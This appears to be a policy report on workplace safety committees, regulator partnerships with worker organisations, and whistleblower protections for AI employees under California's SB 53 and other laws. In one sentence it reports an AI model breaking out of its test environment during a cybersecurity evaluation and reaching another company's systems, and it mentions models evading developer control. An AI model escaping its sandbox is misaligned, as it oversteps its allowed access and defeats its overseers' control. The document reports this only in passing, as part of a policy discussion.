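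The committees lacked the power to make anyone act. *Joint Committees* (Egarian, 1990) describes how local managers passed expensive problems up to a state office, where the committees had little influence. The state kept rejecting the union's proposals for spending the safety budget, so less than a third of the $900,000 in the latest agreement was spent. After five years, the rate of injury and illness among these workers had risen to 15.3%. The union was still filing about seven complaints a month with the state's safety regulator over problems the committees had failed to solve.

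Angela DeVito, a safety specialist who worked for the union, thought the committees had drawn the union's energy away from independent action. Members felt free to take part in joint activities but feared reprisals if they joined the union's own. A committee can therefore make workers less outspoken if it lets them raise concerns safely but gives them no safe way to press for changes.

Egarian worked for another union and wanted to persuade readers that committees could not replace union action. Her account has no comparison group, and the injury rate may have risen because the committees improved reporting. The unspent budget is harder to dismiss, because better reporting would not stop a state from spending money it had agreed to spend.

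Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Ontario made committees compulsory in 1979, and a survey of 3,000 of them six years later found very low compliance with the law. After a decade, serious claims for lost working time had risen by more than 30% and permanent disability claims had more than doubled. According to the inspectors' union, the government had cut the number of inspectors, and those who remained rarely ordered employers to fix anything and referred disputes back to the committees. The rise in claims doesn't prove that the committees failed, because claims can also rise when there are more workers or when more injured workers apply. But a regulator isn't enforcing the law when it sends disputes back to committees that have no power to settle them.

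Egarian also describes mechanics employed by the state of Massachusetts, whose committee had identified asbestos as a hazard of brake work. The committee organised training and wrote procedures, but managers said there was no money for equipment. The mechanics then refused to work on brakes. Management paid for protection only when this refusal made it more expensive not to. After four months, it installed asbestos enclosures in every garage, for a little over $15,000, and paid for respirators and medical examinations.

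Unions can also negotiate a less drastic way to force a decision. In Philadelphia, a transport workers' union won joint inspections of bus depots and rail stations in 1989. When managers would not act on a committee's recommendation, the union could take the dispute to fast-track arbitration. An AI developer could give its committee a similar right to arbitration without letting the committee itself overrule managers.

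### The power to stop dangerous work

In Sweden, a workplace with at least five regular workers must have a safety representative, whom the local union normally appoints for three years. Since 1974, these representatives have been able to halt dangerous work until a labour inspector intervenes, according to lecture notes by the sociologist Anders Kjellberg (2019).

The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* explains how a safety representative can stop work that poses a serious and immediate danger to someone's life or health. The representative tells the employer that the work must stop and writes down the reasons. If the employer agrees about the danger, the regulator doesn't need to get involved. The employer and the representative try to fix the problem together, and work resumes once the representative agrees that it is safe.

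If the employer disagrees, it must call the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same or the next day and sometimes decides by phone. The authority either bans the dangerous work or allows it to resume immediately. Either side can appeal to a court within three weeks.

In Sweden, work stops while people argue, so the employer has a reason to settle the dispute quickly. When a committee can only advise, dangerous work continues during the argument, and an employer who wants to avoid spending money gains from delay. A mistaken stoppage should usually last no more than a day or two, because the representative doesn't make the final decision. If a day's delay cost $1 million and an accident would do $500 million of damage, stopping for a day would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident that day was above 0.2%.

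Most hazards are less urgent, and for these representatives can use the procedure in the authority's *Request for action on working conditions and working hours*. The authority must then decide whether to order the employer to act, impose a ban or do neither, and both sides can appeal. This may be the more useful model for problems such as a skipped safety test, which could be serious without putting anyone in immediate danger.

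Anyone copying the Swedish system would want to know how often representatives stop work and how often inspectors decide they were wrong, but the authority's guidance gives neither figure. A union could misuse the power to gain leverage in a pay dispute, though it would have to expect an inspector within a day or so. Representatives could also be too frightened to use the power, which would be harder to notice because there would be no stoppage on record.

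There is some evidence that fear discourages people from becoming safety representatives. *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report on how to recruit more of them, drew on focus groups that the authority commissioned with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Union participants said that potential recruits worried about falling out with managers and colleagues, and that workers in insecure jobs feared losing them if they seemed troublesome. Employers' groups also mentioned potential conflict as an obstacle. The organisations chose their own participants, so the focus groups can't show how common the fear is.

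Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives. Before the official register closed in 2008, 40 to 45% of the names on it changed each year, so many representatives would have had little time to learn how to challenge an employer. Unions also appoint regional representatives, about 1,550 in 2022, who can visit small workplaces that have at least one union member but no safety committee. They come from outside the workplace, so its owner has less power to punish them for what they find.

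## Partnerships between regulators and worker organisations

Swedish law gives regional safety representatives the right to visit small workplaces. In the United States, organisations that help workers usually need a regulator's cooperation to get inside a workplace. The regulator may also need their help if workers are too frightened to talk to an official. Co-enforcement is a lasting arrangement in which regulators and these organisations help each other in these ways.

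Fine and Gordon (2010), in *Strengthening Labor Standards Enforcement through Partnerships with Workers’ Organizations*, proposed giving unions and worker centres a formal, ongoing role in enforcing basic workplace laws in low-paying American industries, where employers broke those laws every day. Worker centres are community groups that advise and organise low-paid workers, many of them immigrants. The drafters of the main federal wage law had suggested something similar in the 1930s, but nobody had put it into practice.

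*Co-enforcing Labor standards* (Amengual and Fine, 2017) argues that reformers overlooked what worker organisations could contribute when they proposed that regulators choose better targets, change how inspectors work, or rely on private alternatives. It describes one partnership in Argentina and one in the United States, which suggests that co-enforcement can arise under very different institutions. *Enforcing Labor Standards in Partnership with Civil Society* (Fine, 2017) gives the most detailed accounts of who did what, based on partnerships in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

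### Why a bigger budget might not be enough

Fine's central claim is that regulators and worker organisations each have abilities that the other cannot easily replace. A regulator could easily replace a worker centre that only drove inspectors to building sites, but it can't so easily gain the trust of workers who are afraid of both their employer and the government. Worker organisations can persuade these workers to talk, help them reconstruct the hours they worked, and keep pressing the employer after the inspector has moved on. But only the state can demand payroll records, impose fines or close a business.

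In the earlier detection formula, a worker organisation raises r, the chance that each insider reports a breach, while the regulator controls q, the chance that it confirms a report and acts on it. With the same invented starting figures, doubling r to 4% raises the overall chance of detection from 13.7% to 20.9%, and doubling q to 100% raises it to 22.4%. Doing both raises it to 36.8%, a gain of 23 percentage points. The two separate gains add up to only 16, because extra reports add more to the chance of detection when the regulator confirms and acts on every one.

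A regulator can hire people whom workers already trust, as San Francisco's labour standards office did when it hired an investigator from one of its partner organisations. A few of its other investigators told Fine that their own backgrounds let them build relationships with workers just as well without an intermediary. Fine (2018), in *New Approaches to Enforcing Labor Standards*, also concedes that a full-time investigator in every workplace could partly replace what workers know, but thinks this would be too expensive and politically impossible. So the case for partnership rests partly on cost. It would be weaker for frontier AI, which has so few workplaces that a government could afford to put an inspector in each one, though employees might still not trust the inspector.

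### From a tip to $525,000

The Chinese Progressive Association has organised Chinese immigrants in San Francisco since 1972. In late 2009, the association and investigators from the city's labour standards office found that Dick Lee Pastry had underpaid seven employees for nearly four years and falsified its payroll records. The employees worked six days a week, in shifts of 11 to 14 hours, for about $550 twice a month, or between $3.02 and $3.91 an hour.

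The association contributed most at the start. Linshao Chin, the investigator who had worked there, told Fine that it takes a lot to build enough trust for workers even to fill in a form.

The city contributed legal power. Patel and Fisk explain that San Francisco employers must keep payroll records for four years, and that the law presumes an employer without proper records has broken the rules unless it proves otherwise. The office can also cite an employer for retaliation without asking a judge first, and claim the property of an employer that doesn't pay.

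The owners of Dick Lee Pastry tried to obstruct the investigation, cut the hours of workers who cooperated, and fired one of them. In July 2011, the city attorney sued the company, putting the unpaid wages and interest at over $440,000. With penalties, the city eventually recovered $525,000, or $75,000 for each underpaid worker. The partnership had not prevented retaliation, and workers earning about $13,000 a year had to wait more than a year and a half for the city to sue.

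The association later spent more than a year visiting employees of the restaurant Yank Sing at home and meeting them individually. More than 90 employees who had previously refused to talk to investigators filed claims. The case ended in a $4 million settlement, with kitchen and other back-of-house workers receiving $30,000 to $60,000 each.

### Three cities compared

The partnerships differed in what the state could do and in who paid for the organisations' work.

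| Partnership | Worker organisation's role | State's role | Public money for the organisation | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, unpaid wages | Calculated the debt, negotiated, sent demand letters | Police arrested employers who still didn't pay | None | Still running after 14 years |
| Austin, construction safety | Surveyed building sites and reported hazards | OSHA inspected and imposed penalties | A training grant | Joint inspection campaign; more OSHA inspectors |
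| Los Angeles, car washes | Prepared claims and found witnesses | State and city agencies inspected, sued and prosecuted | None directly | $1.25 million for 54 workers in one case |
| San Francisco, all low-paid work | Taught workers their rights and referred complaints | City office investigated; city attorney sued | About $200,000 a year at first, later $660,000 or more | Partners' complaints led to 85% of wages recovered in 2014–15 |

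In Austin, the Workers Defense Project, a worker centre, persuaded the police to treat some unpaid wages as theft. If negotiation failed, the centre sent the employer a demand letter with a police memo explaining the law. An employer who didn't pay within ten days could be arrested. One detective spent 20 to 30% of her time on these cases and said the centre did much of the investigative work. The arrangement cost the city little, but it didn't work for every claim. The law didn't cover workers owed only overtime, and large groups could recover more by suing.

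The same centre made a formal agreement with OSHA in 2010. Its staff visited building sites, spoke to workers and reported hazards to the agency. They learned to report selectively, because OSHA had to investigate every complaint it received and minor ones used up inspectors' time. An organisation that sorts complaints before passing them on could reduce the danger that weak reports crowd out good ones, but it would also decide which workers the regulator heard about.

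The Los Angeles campaign, CLEAN, was a coalition of unions and community groups that focused on car washes, an industry with about 18,000 workers. Its first large target was two brothers who owned four car washes. After several agencies investigated them, a court sentenced the brothers to a year in prison and ordered them to pay $1.25 million in wages. CLEAN then wrote to every car wash owner in the city about the sentences, which is an inexpensive way to make other employers think they are more likely to be caught. In focus groups in 2014, workers at some non-union car washes said they now received cheques instead of cash, or gloves and aprons that their employers had previously refused to provide.

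### How much the partnerships achieved

San Francisco has the best figures. The table splits the back wages and interest the city collected by whether the complaint came through its partner organisations.

| Fiscal year | Total | Through partners | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | $0.73 million | $0.15 million (20%) | $0.58 million |
| 2012–13 | $1.80 million | $0.70 million (39%) | $1.10 million |
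| 2013–14 | $2.49 million | $1.39 million (56%) | $1.09 million |
| 2014–15 | $4.53 million | $3.85 million (85%) | $0.68 million |

Nearly all of the growth in recovered wages between 2010–11 and 2014–15 came through the partners, but the city might have recovered some of this money without them. Other complaints brought in 38% less in the last year than in the year before, so some workers may have gone to a partner instead of directly to the city. A single settlement as large as Yank Sing's could by itself explain the last year's jump, and recovered wages can also rise because employers are cheating more.

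Case studies without comparison groups cannot measure how much difference co-enforcement makes. The early research also deliberately looked for successful cases, as Fine acknowledges. Patel helped to run the San Francisco programme that she and Fisk assess, so she knew it in detail but had reason to think well of it. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, favours these programmes, but its report *Power in partnership* lists their effect on deterring violations as a subject for further research.

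A city could find out more by funding partners in some industries first and choosing those industries at random, as Boudreau did with Bangladeshi factories. It would need to survey workers in all the industries, because official complaints would leave out workers who stayed silent.

### Testing Fine's conditions for success

Fine concludes that partnerships last longest when each side recognises what the other can do, the work concentrates on one industry, and political support is strong. They also often need formal agreements and funding to stay effective. Three cities are too few to test these conditions properly, but the evidence from them is stronger for some conditions than for others.

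The evidence is strongest for political support. Under an earlier governor, California's labour agency told campaigners that it didn't want to work with them. A new governor appointed Julie Su, a former advocate for immigrant workers, to run it. Her staff gave CLEAN the names and addresses of workers to help it find more witnesses, and let its organisers brief investigators before visits. The industry and the campaign were the same, so the change of leadership probably made the difference. But all three partnerships had powerful Democratic allies, so they don't show how a partnership could survive a hostile government.

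Public funding seems less essential. The Austin police partnership lasted at least 14 years without it, while San Francisco's partners had contracts and money but still struggled to get information from the city. It is also unclear whether a partnership needs to focus on one industry. San Francisco's contracts assigned its partners to language and ethnic communities, and the programme was in its second decade when Patel and Fisk wrote about it. Fine counts it as focused because much of the work involved restaurants and home care, but if two industries are enough to meet the condition, few partnerships would fail it.

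San Francisco also fits the mutual recognition account poorly, because some investigators doubted that the partnership should exist. It may have survived because a city law required it. Giving a new AI regulator a legal duty to work with employees could therefore be safer than relying on its officials to choose to.

Worker organisations need funding, and each source can compromise them. CLEAN depended on union funding, and there was concern about how long it would last. The Workers Defense Project charged developers a fee to monitor their building sites, so it could lose income by being too strict. San Francisco's partner organisations lobbied city legislators for bigger budgets for themselves and the labour standards office, which gave each side a reason not to criticise the other. The Economic Policy Institute suggests using penalties collected from employers. That funding wouldn't depend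 on an annual budget vote, but it could tempt an enforcer to pursue fines instead of safer workplaces.

### Disputes over secrecy and favouritism

Worker organisations in San Francisco complained that the city didn't keep them informed about cases. Donna Levitt, who ran the labour standards office, said that once a partner had brought in a worker, her staff would communicate with the worker instead of the organisation. Some organisers told her that this made them hesitate to refer cases. If an organisation persuades someone to take a risk and then can't say what is happening, it loses credibility with the next person it approaches.

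Not every partner had this problem. The Austin detective told Fine that she never refused to answer the Workers Defense Project's questions on grounds of confidentiality. An AI regulator would have to keep far more information confidential than a police officer pursuing unpaid wages. But it could at least tell an employee organisation whether it had opened a case, interviewed the witnesses and reached a decision, without describing any dangerous capability.

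Some San Francisco investigators thought that paying worker organisations compromised the city's neutrality, and that a partner organisation should stop campaigning against an employer after referring a case. Su rejected this idea of neutrality. "We are on the side of the law", she said, so a company that broke the law would naturally see enforcement as biased.

A regulator can more easily answer charges of favouritism when its partner only helps to prove violations than when enforcement also helps the partner to recruit members. California requires car washes to post a bond that can be used to pay workers if the owner doesn't. At CLEAN's urging, the state raised the bond from $15,000 to $150,000 and exempted any car wash with a union contract. Nearly 40 car washes then unionised. The exemption covered even unionised owners with a bad record, while non-union owners who had always paid properly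 still needed the bond. San Francisco did more to avoid charges of favouritism by banning its partners from recruiting members, raising funds or organising workplaces as part of their contracted work.

### Who may walk around with the inspector

These tensions became a national dispute when OSHA changed its rule on who may accompany an inspector. Since 1970, federal law has required that a representative authorised by the employees have the chance to join the inspection. OSHA's 1971 regulation added that this person "shall be an employee(s) of the employer", unless the inspector saw good cause to include an outsider, such as a safety engineer.

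In 2013, OSHA wrote in a letter that workers without a union could choose someone from a union or community group to represent them during inspections. A business federation sued in 2016. In February 2017, a federal judge ruled that the letter "flatly contradicts" the regulation, although he thought OSHA had read the law correctly. OSHA withdrew the letter three months after President Trump first took office, rather than trying to amend the regulation.

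The agency did amend the regulation under President Biden. OSHA's *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process* (2024) says the representative may be an employee or a third party. A third party may be useful because they know about similar hazards or workplaces, or speak the workers' language. The inspector must still find good cause why the third party is reasonably necessary to the inspection, and can remove anyone who disrupts it.

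Employers' groups sued in Texas in May 2024, before the rule took effect, arguing that the law doesn't authorise it and that OSHA adopted it arbitrarily. According to Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection Suit* (2025), they also say the rule violates their constitutional property rights by forcing them to admit people who don't work for the government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber v. OSHA* (2024) adds that unions want to use the rule to get into workplaces they hope to organise, and quotes one calling it "potentially huge!"

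OSHA replies that the law requires only that employees authorise their representative. It regards the rule as a narrow clarification that leaves the inspector in charge. OSHA has the better argument about what the law says, since even the judge who ruled against it in 2017 agreed with its reading. The property argument is harder to dismiss, because Congress can't authorise something the constitution forbids. Unions may well use inspections to meet potential members, but this doesn't make them less able to spot a hazard. An inspector can also refuse someone who has nothing to contribute.

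The rule took effect on 31 May 2024, and the Chamber still lists its case as pending. The outcome may make little practical difference, because *Walk Like a CSHO* (2026), a note by Sidley, a law firm that advises employers, reported in February that OSHA had made "little to no use" of the revised rule. The inspector's discretion reassures employers, but it also lets an unsympathetic administration ignore the rule without repealing it.

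The people in charge had also changed. When the employers sued, the defendants included Julie Su, by then the acting US labour secretary. A year later, the acting head of OSHA was Amanda Wood Laihow, who had directed labour policy for the National Association of Manufacturers. That association is one of the plaintiffs, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion for Summary Judgement*, and had asked the new labour secretary to rescind the rule.

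States that run their own safety agencies can keep such a rule even if the federal one ends. Michigan and Kentucky have adopted matching rules, and California proposed one in February 2026. Kentucky's may not outlast the federal rule, because state law forbids Kentucky from being stricter than OSHA, according to a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government.

Any AI regulator that copied the federal rule would need to change the provision that lets employers keep employees' representatives out of areas containing trade secrets. The exclusion might cover one production line in a factory, but at an AI developer it could cover the test records, the safeguards and the model, leaving the representative with little to inspect.

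### A contract between brands and unions

A contract gives worker organisations a right that doesn't depend on who runs the regulator. After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with clothing brands, eventually more than 200 of them. The Alliance, whose factory committees Boudreau studied, was a separate agreement among companies that no unions signed.

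Under the Accord, brands paid for independent inspections and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Workers could take safety complaints to the Accord's own staff. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision.

The unions brought two arbitration cases, both in 2016, against brands they accused of not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. Two cases among so many companies could mean that the threat of arbitration worked, or that arbitration was too slow and expensive to use often. Local politics also affected the Accord. After a long legal fight over whether it could continue to operate in Bangladesh, it handed its work there in 2020 to a new body in which factory owners share control with the brands and unions.

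The White House accord on AI has no arbitration clause, and no employee organisation signed it. AI developers could agree to an arbitration clause and to employee organisations as signatories without waiting for a new law. The pressure that made the Bangladesh Accord work came from the factories' customers, and it would be harder to reproduce. A clothing brand can move its orders to another factory, but a business that relies on one of the few leading AI models has less choice.

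## What laws and company policies let AI employees report

Without such a contract, an AI developer's employees have to rely on whistleblower laws and the company's own policies. These set out what an employee may report and who has to listen, but they can't show whether managers obey them or whether frightened employees use them.

Most frontier AI developers have their headquarters in California, so that state's laws matter most. One law covers reports of illegal conduct in any industry, and another, SB 53, covers reports of catastrophic danger from AI.

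### Illegal conduct and lawful danger

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report information to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*). Employees can meet this standard even if they turn out to be wrong.

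Section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger to the public that breaks no law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research organisation LawAI, gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model can be coaxed into giving extremely effective help with making biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway and an employee warns the government, section 1102.5 protects the employee only if the release was illegal.

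Trade secret law makes the same distinction. Since 2016, a federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who shows officials secret test results because the results are alarming, without suspecting a violation, can't count on this immunity.

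### Who counts as a covered employee

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law gave every employee of a large developer more to report under section 1102.5, because the company now breaks state law if it departs from its published framework, misstates its compliance or fails to report a critical safety incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee who reports such a violation to the authorities is legally protected.

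SB 53 also lets a smaller group, "covered employees", report danger that breaks no law. They are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, according to Luskin (2025) in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

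It is unclear how many employees are covered. The theft of a model is a critical safety incident if it leads to a loss of property, so LawAI suggests that everyone who works on information security might be covered. On a narrow reading, only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk would be. A court may have to decide, probably in a case brought by someone who has already lost their job.

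It can also be hard to tell which companies the law applies to, because that depends on how much computing power they used to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two developers publicly known to have passed the threshold, OpenAI and xAI. More have probably passed it since, but an employee outside the training team may not know how much computing power their own company used.

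### More than 50 people or $1 billion

A covered employee who reports a lawful danger must have reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be foreseeable and material, threaten more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and involve a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
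- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This leaves out some very serious dangers. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count, however much damage it does. Neither does a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives. Hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened in separate events at different times.

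The threshold could also have excluded a warning about a real incident. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems. Under SB 53, a safety researcher who had foreseen this could have reported it as a danger only if they had reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

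The text of SB 53 supports the view that it protects warnings given before anyone has been hurt, because a foreseeable risk is enough. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, that he thought it protected reports made before or after harm. Critics disagree, and the outlet reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but the definition of that term determines which employees are covered and doesn't limit them to reporting incidents that have already happened.

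Employees need reasonable cause to believe that a danger is large enough, which is less than proof. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy overstated this test when she objected that an employee would need a crystal ball to prove it. But the law sets a minimum size for the harm and no minimum probability. If a researcher thinks a flaw has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, the possible harm is easily large enough, but the researcher can't be sure that a court would consider a 1% risk "material".

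### Who has to answer a report

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53. These employees need only believe in good faith that their information indicates such a danger or violation. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use the channel to report violations too.

The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done. To update an employee who reports anonymously, it will need something like a numbered mailbox that only that employee can open. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

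LawAI points out that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected by SB 53's ban on retaliation. An employee who sincerely but unreasonably suspects a violation may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if managers work out who sent the report and retaliate.

Only the company must tell the employee what became of a report; California officials have no duty to reply. Employees can call a hotline run by the Attorney General, who refers calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

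Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. This list omits the risk of exposing the employee, though the law protects employees' confidentiality in the anonymised annual summary that the Attorney General must produce from 1 January 2027. Those summaries should give the first official indication of how many people use the law.

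### What an employee can win

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Workers face a much heavier burden under the federal workplace safety law.

A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak up. The order stays in force if the company appeals. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. According to LawAI, any employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53 can also use the shifted burden of proof and seek the temporary orders.

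It is less clear how much money the employee could receive. Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and that it lets companies send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI thinks employees could claim damages under the existing Labor Code. Fired employees can also use California's public policy exception, the kind of court-made protection that Johnson and colleagues linked to fewer workplace injuries.

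The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from the threat of a lawsuit.

### One skipped test, three people

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases one without the test. Three people in California find out. The table shows whether each of them can safely report it to the state Attorney General.

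| Who finds out | The SB 53 framework promised the test | Only a voluntary policy promised it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher on the staff | Yes, under SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Only if skipping the test creates a catastrophic danger |
| Engineer in another team | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No |
| Contractor | No | No |

If the test was in the company's framework, the company broke the law by not following the framework, so an employee can report the violation without estimating how many people the model might kill. The employee can report it to the Attorney General, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Telling a friend on the safety team might not count if the friend lacks that authority.

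If the test was only in a voluntary policy, the engineer has no violation to report. This could easily happen at a company like Anthropic, which keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. But if the company also publishes a materially false statement that it ran the test, the engineer could report that statement, because SB 53 prohibits false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

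Both employees should also check which version of the framework was in force on the day of the release. If the company had already removed the test from the document, skipping it would not have violated the framework.

Neither law covers contractors. AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so the contractor may know most about the missing test. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. A tester employed by an outside firm may have rights against that firm under section 1102.5, but those rights wouldn't stop the developer from cancelling the firm's contract.

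Even a fully protected report may have little effect. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the framework, and SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate or the company to withdraw the model while it runs the test.

### Why California narrowed the law

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced this list with the narrow group of covered employees. The final law also cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropped outside audits.

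This went against expert advice that California had requested. Governor Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The experts published it in June 2025 and recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, which they said would bring "stronger accountability benefits".

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if the bill protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. His group wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into disputes. The narrower version may have another advantage, according to LawAI, because people responsible for safety are likely to make better-informed reports.

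Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the narrowing threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and let them report hazards that break no law. California's health care law also protects patients who report unsafe conditions.

The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving contractors unprotected. LawAI warns that if a law protected every kind of disclosure, a company could get a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, and it keeps employees' reports out of public records. A contractor's report to the Attorney General would reveal no more than the same report from an employee.

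Gandhi's worry about the number of reports is more persuasive, since weak reports can crowd out good ones. But every employee may already report illegal conduct under section 1102.5, so the narrow definition mainly excludes contractors, along with employees outside safety roles who see a danger that breaks no law. The state could have limited the number of weak reports by hiring technical staff to sort them, as OSHA does with workplace complaints.

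It is still unclear who asked for the changes. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and the legislature released no records of direct communications with him or his staff.

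### Other states

New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Three states have passed frontier AI laws that follow California's approach.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | In force |
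| New York's RAISE Act | No provisions of its own | No provisions of its own | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | A substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | In force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Covered employees | A public safety risk from catastrophic AI risk, or a violation of the act | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Covered employees | Concerns about catastrophic risk | In force since 1 October 2026; anonymous channel due by 1 January 2027 |

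New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, gives AI workers the broadest protection of the five. An amendment removed the whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This may matter little, because workers can still use section 740. LawAI notes that section 740 covers contractors, and that significant harm to even one person is enough for a report to be protected. It also allows punitive damages for wilful retaliation. Its main drawback is that workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

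In New York, the contractor and the engineer from the example could therefore both report the skipped test as a danger, without showing that anyone had broken the law or that 50 people might die. Illinois's general law also protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity is dangerous, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among states in protecting such reports.

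Illinois's new AI law may be less useful at first. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that covered employees can report violations of the act as well as catastrophic danger. The whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish safety frameworks or hire auditors until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that skips a promised test during 2027 may therefore not be violating the act.

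California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents as Illinois's improvements on it. Illinois's improvement is the annual outside audit, which gives employees access to an independent auditor who may already be examining the test records.

Connecticut's law is weaker. According to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, and the law does not cover a model evading human control. A safety researcher worried about that would need another ground for a report.

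### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. Under the act's timetable, Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, board members, and people who have left the company or haven't started yet. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks the lack of such protection in California could strongly discourage reporting, because in many Bay Area couples both partners work in AI.

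The person can report actual or potential breaches, but needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They may go to the authorities without telling the employer first. They may also go public if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. A company or national authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and, within three months, explain what it has done, although authorities can take six months in justified cases. Since November 2025, people have also been able to report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through an online tool.

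The directive applies only to breaches of law, so it doesn't cover every danger. If a developer skips a test it promised under the EU's Code of Practice, an employee who reports this needs to connect the omission to a duty in the AI Act. This should often be possible, since the act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The larger difficulty is that each member state applies the directive through its own law and courts, which may give little help to an engineer dismissed in San Francisco, even if the model is sold across Europe. Employees at developers' research offices in the EU could benefit more directly.

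### Bills before Congress

No federal whistleblower law was written for AI employees, but Sayidali and colleagues described three proposals in August 2026. They consider the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* the strongest. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths required. It would also prevent companies from forcing whistleblowers' claims into arbitration.

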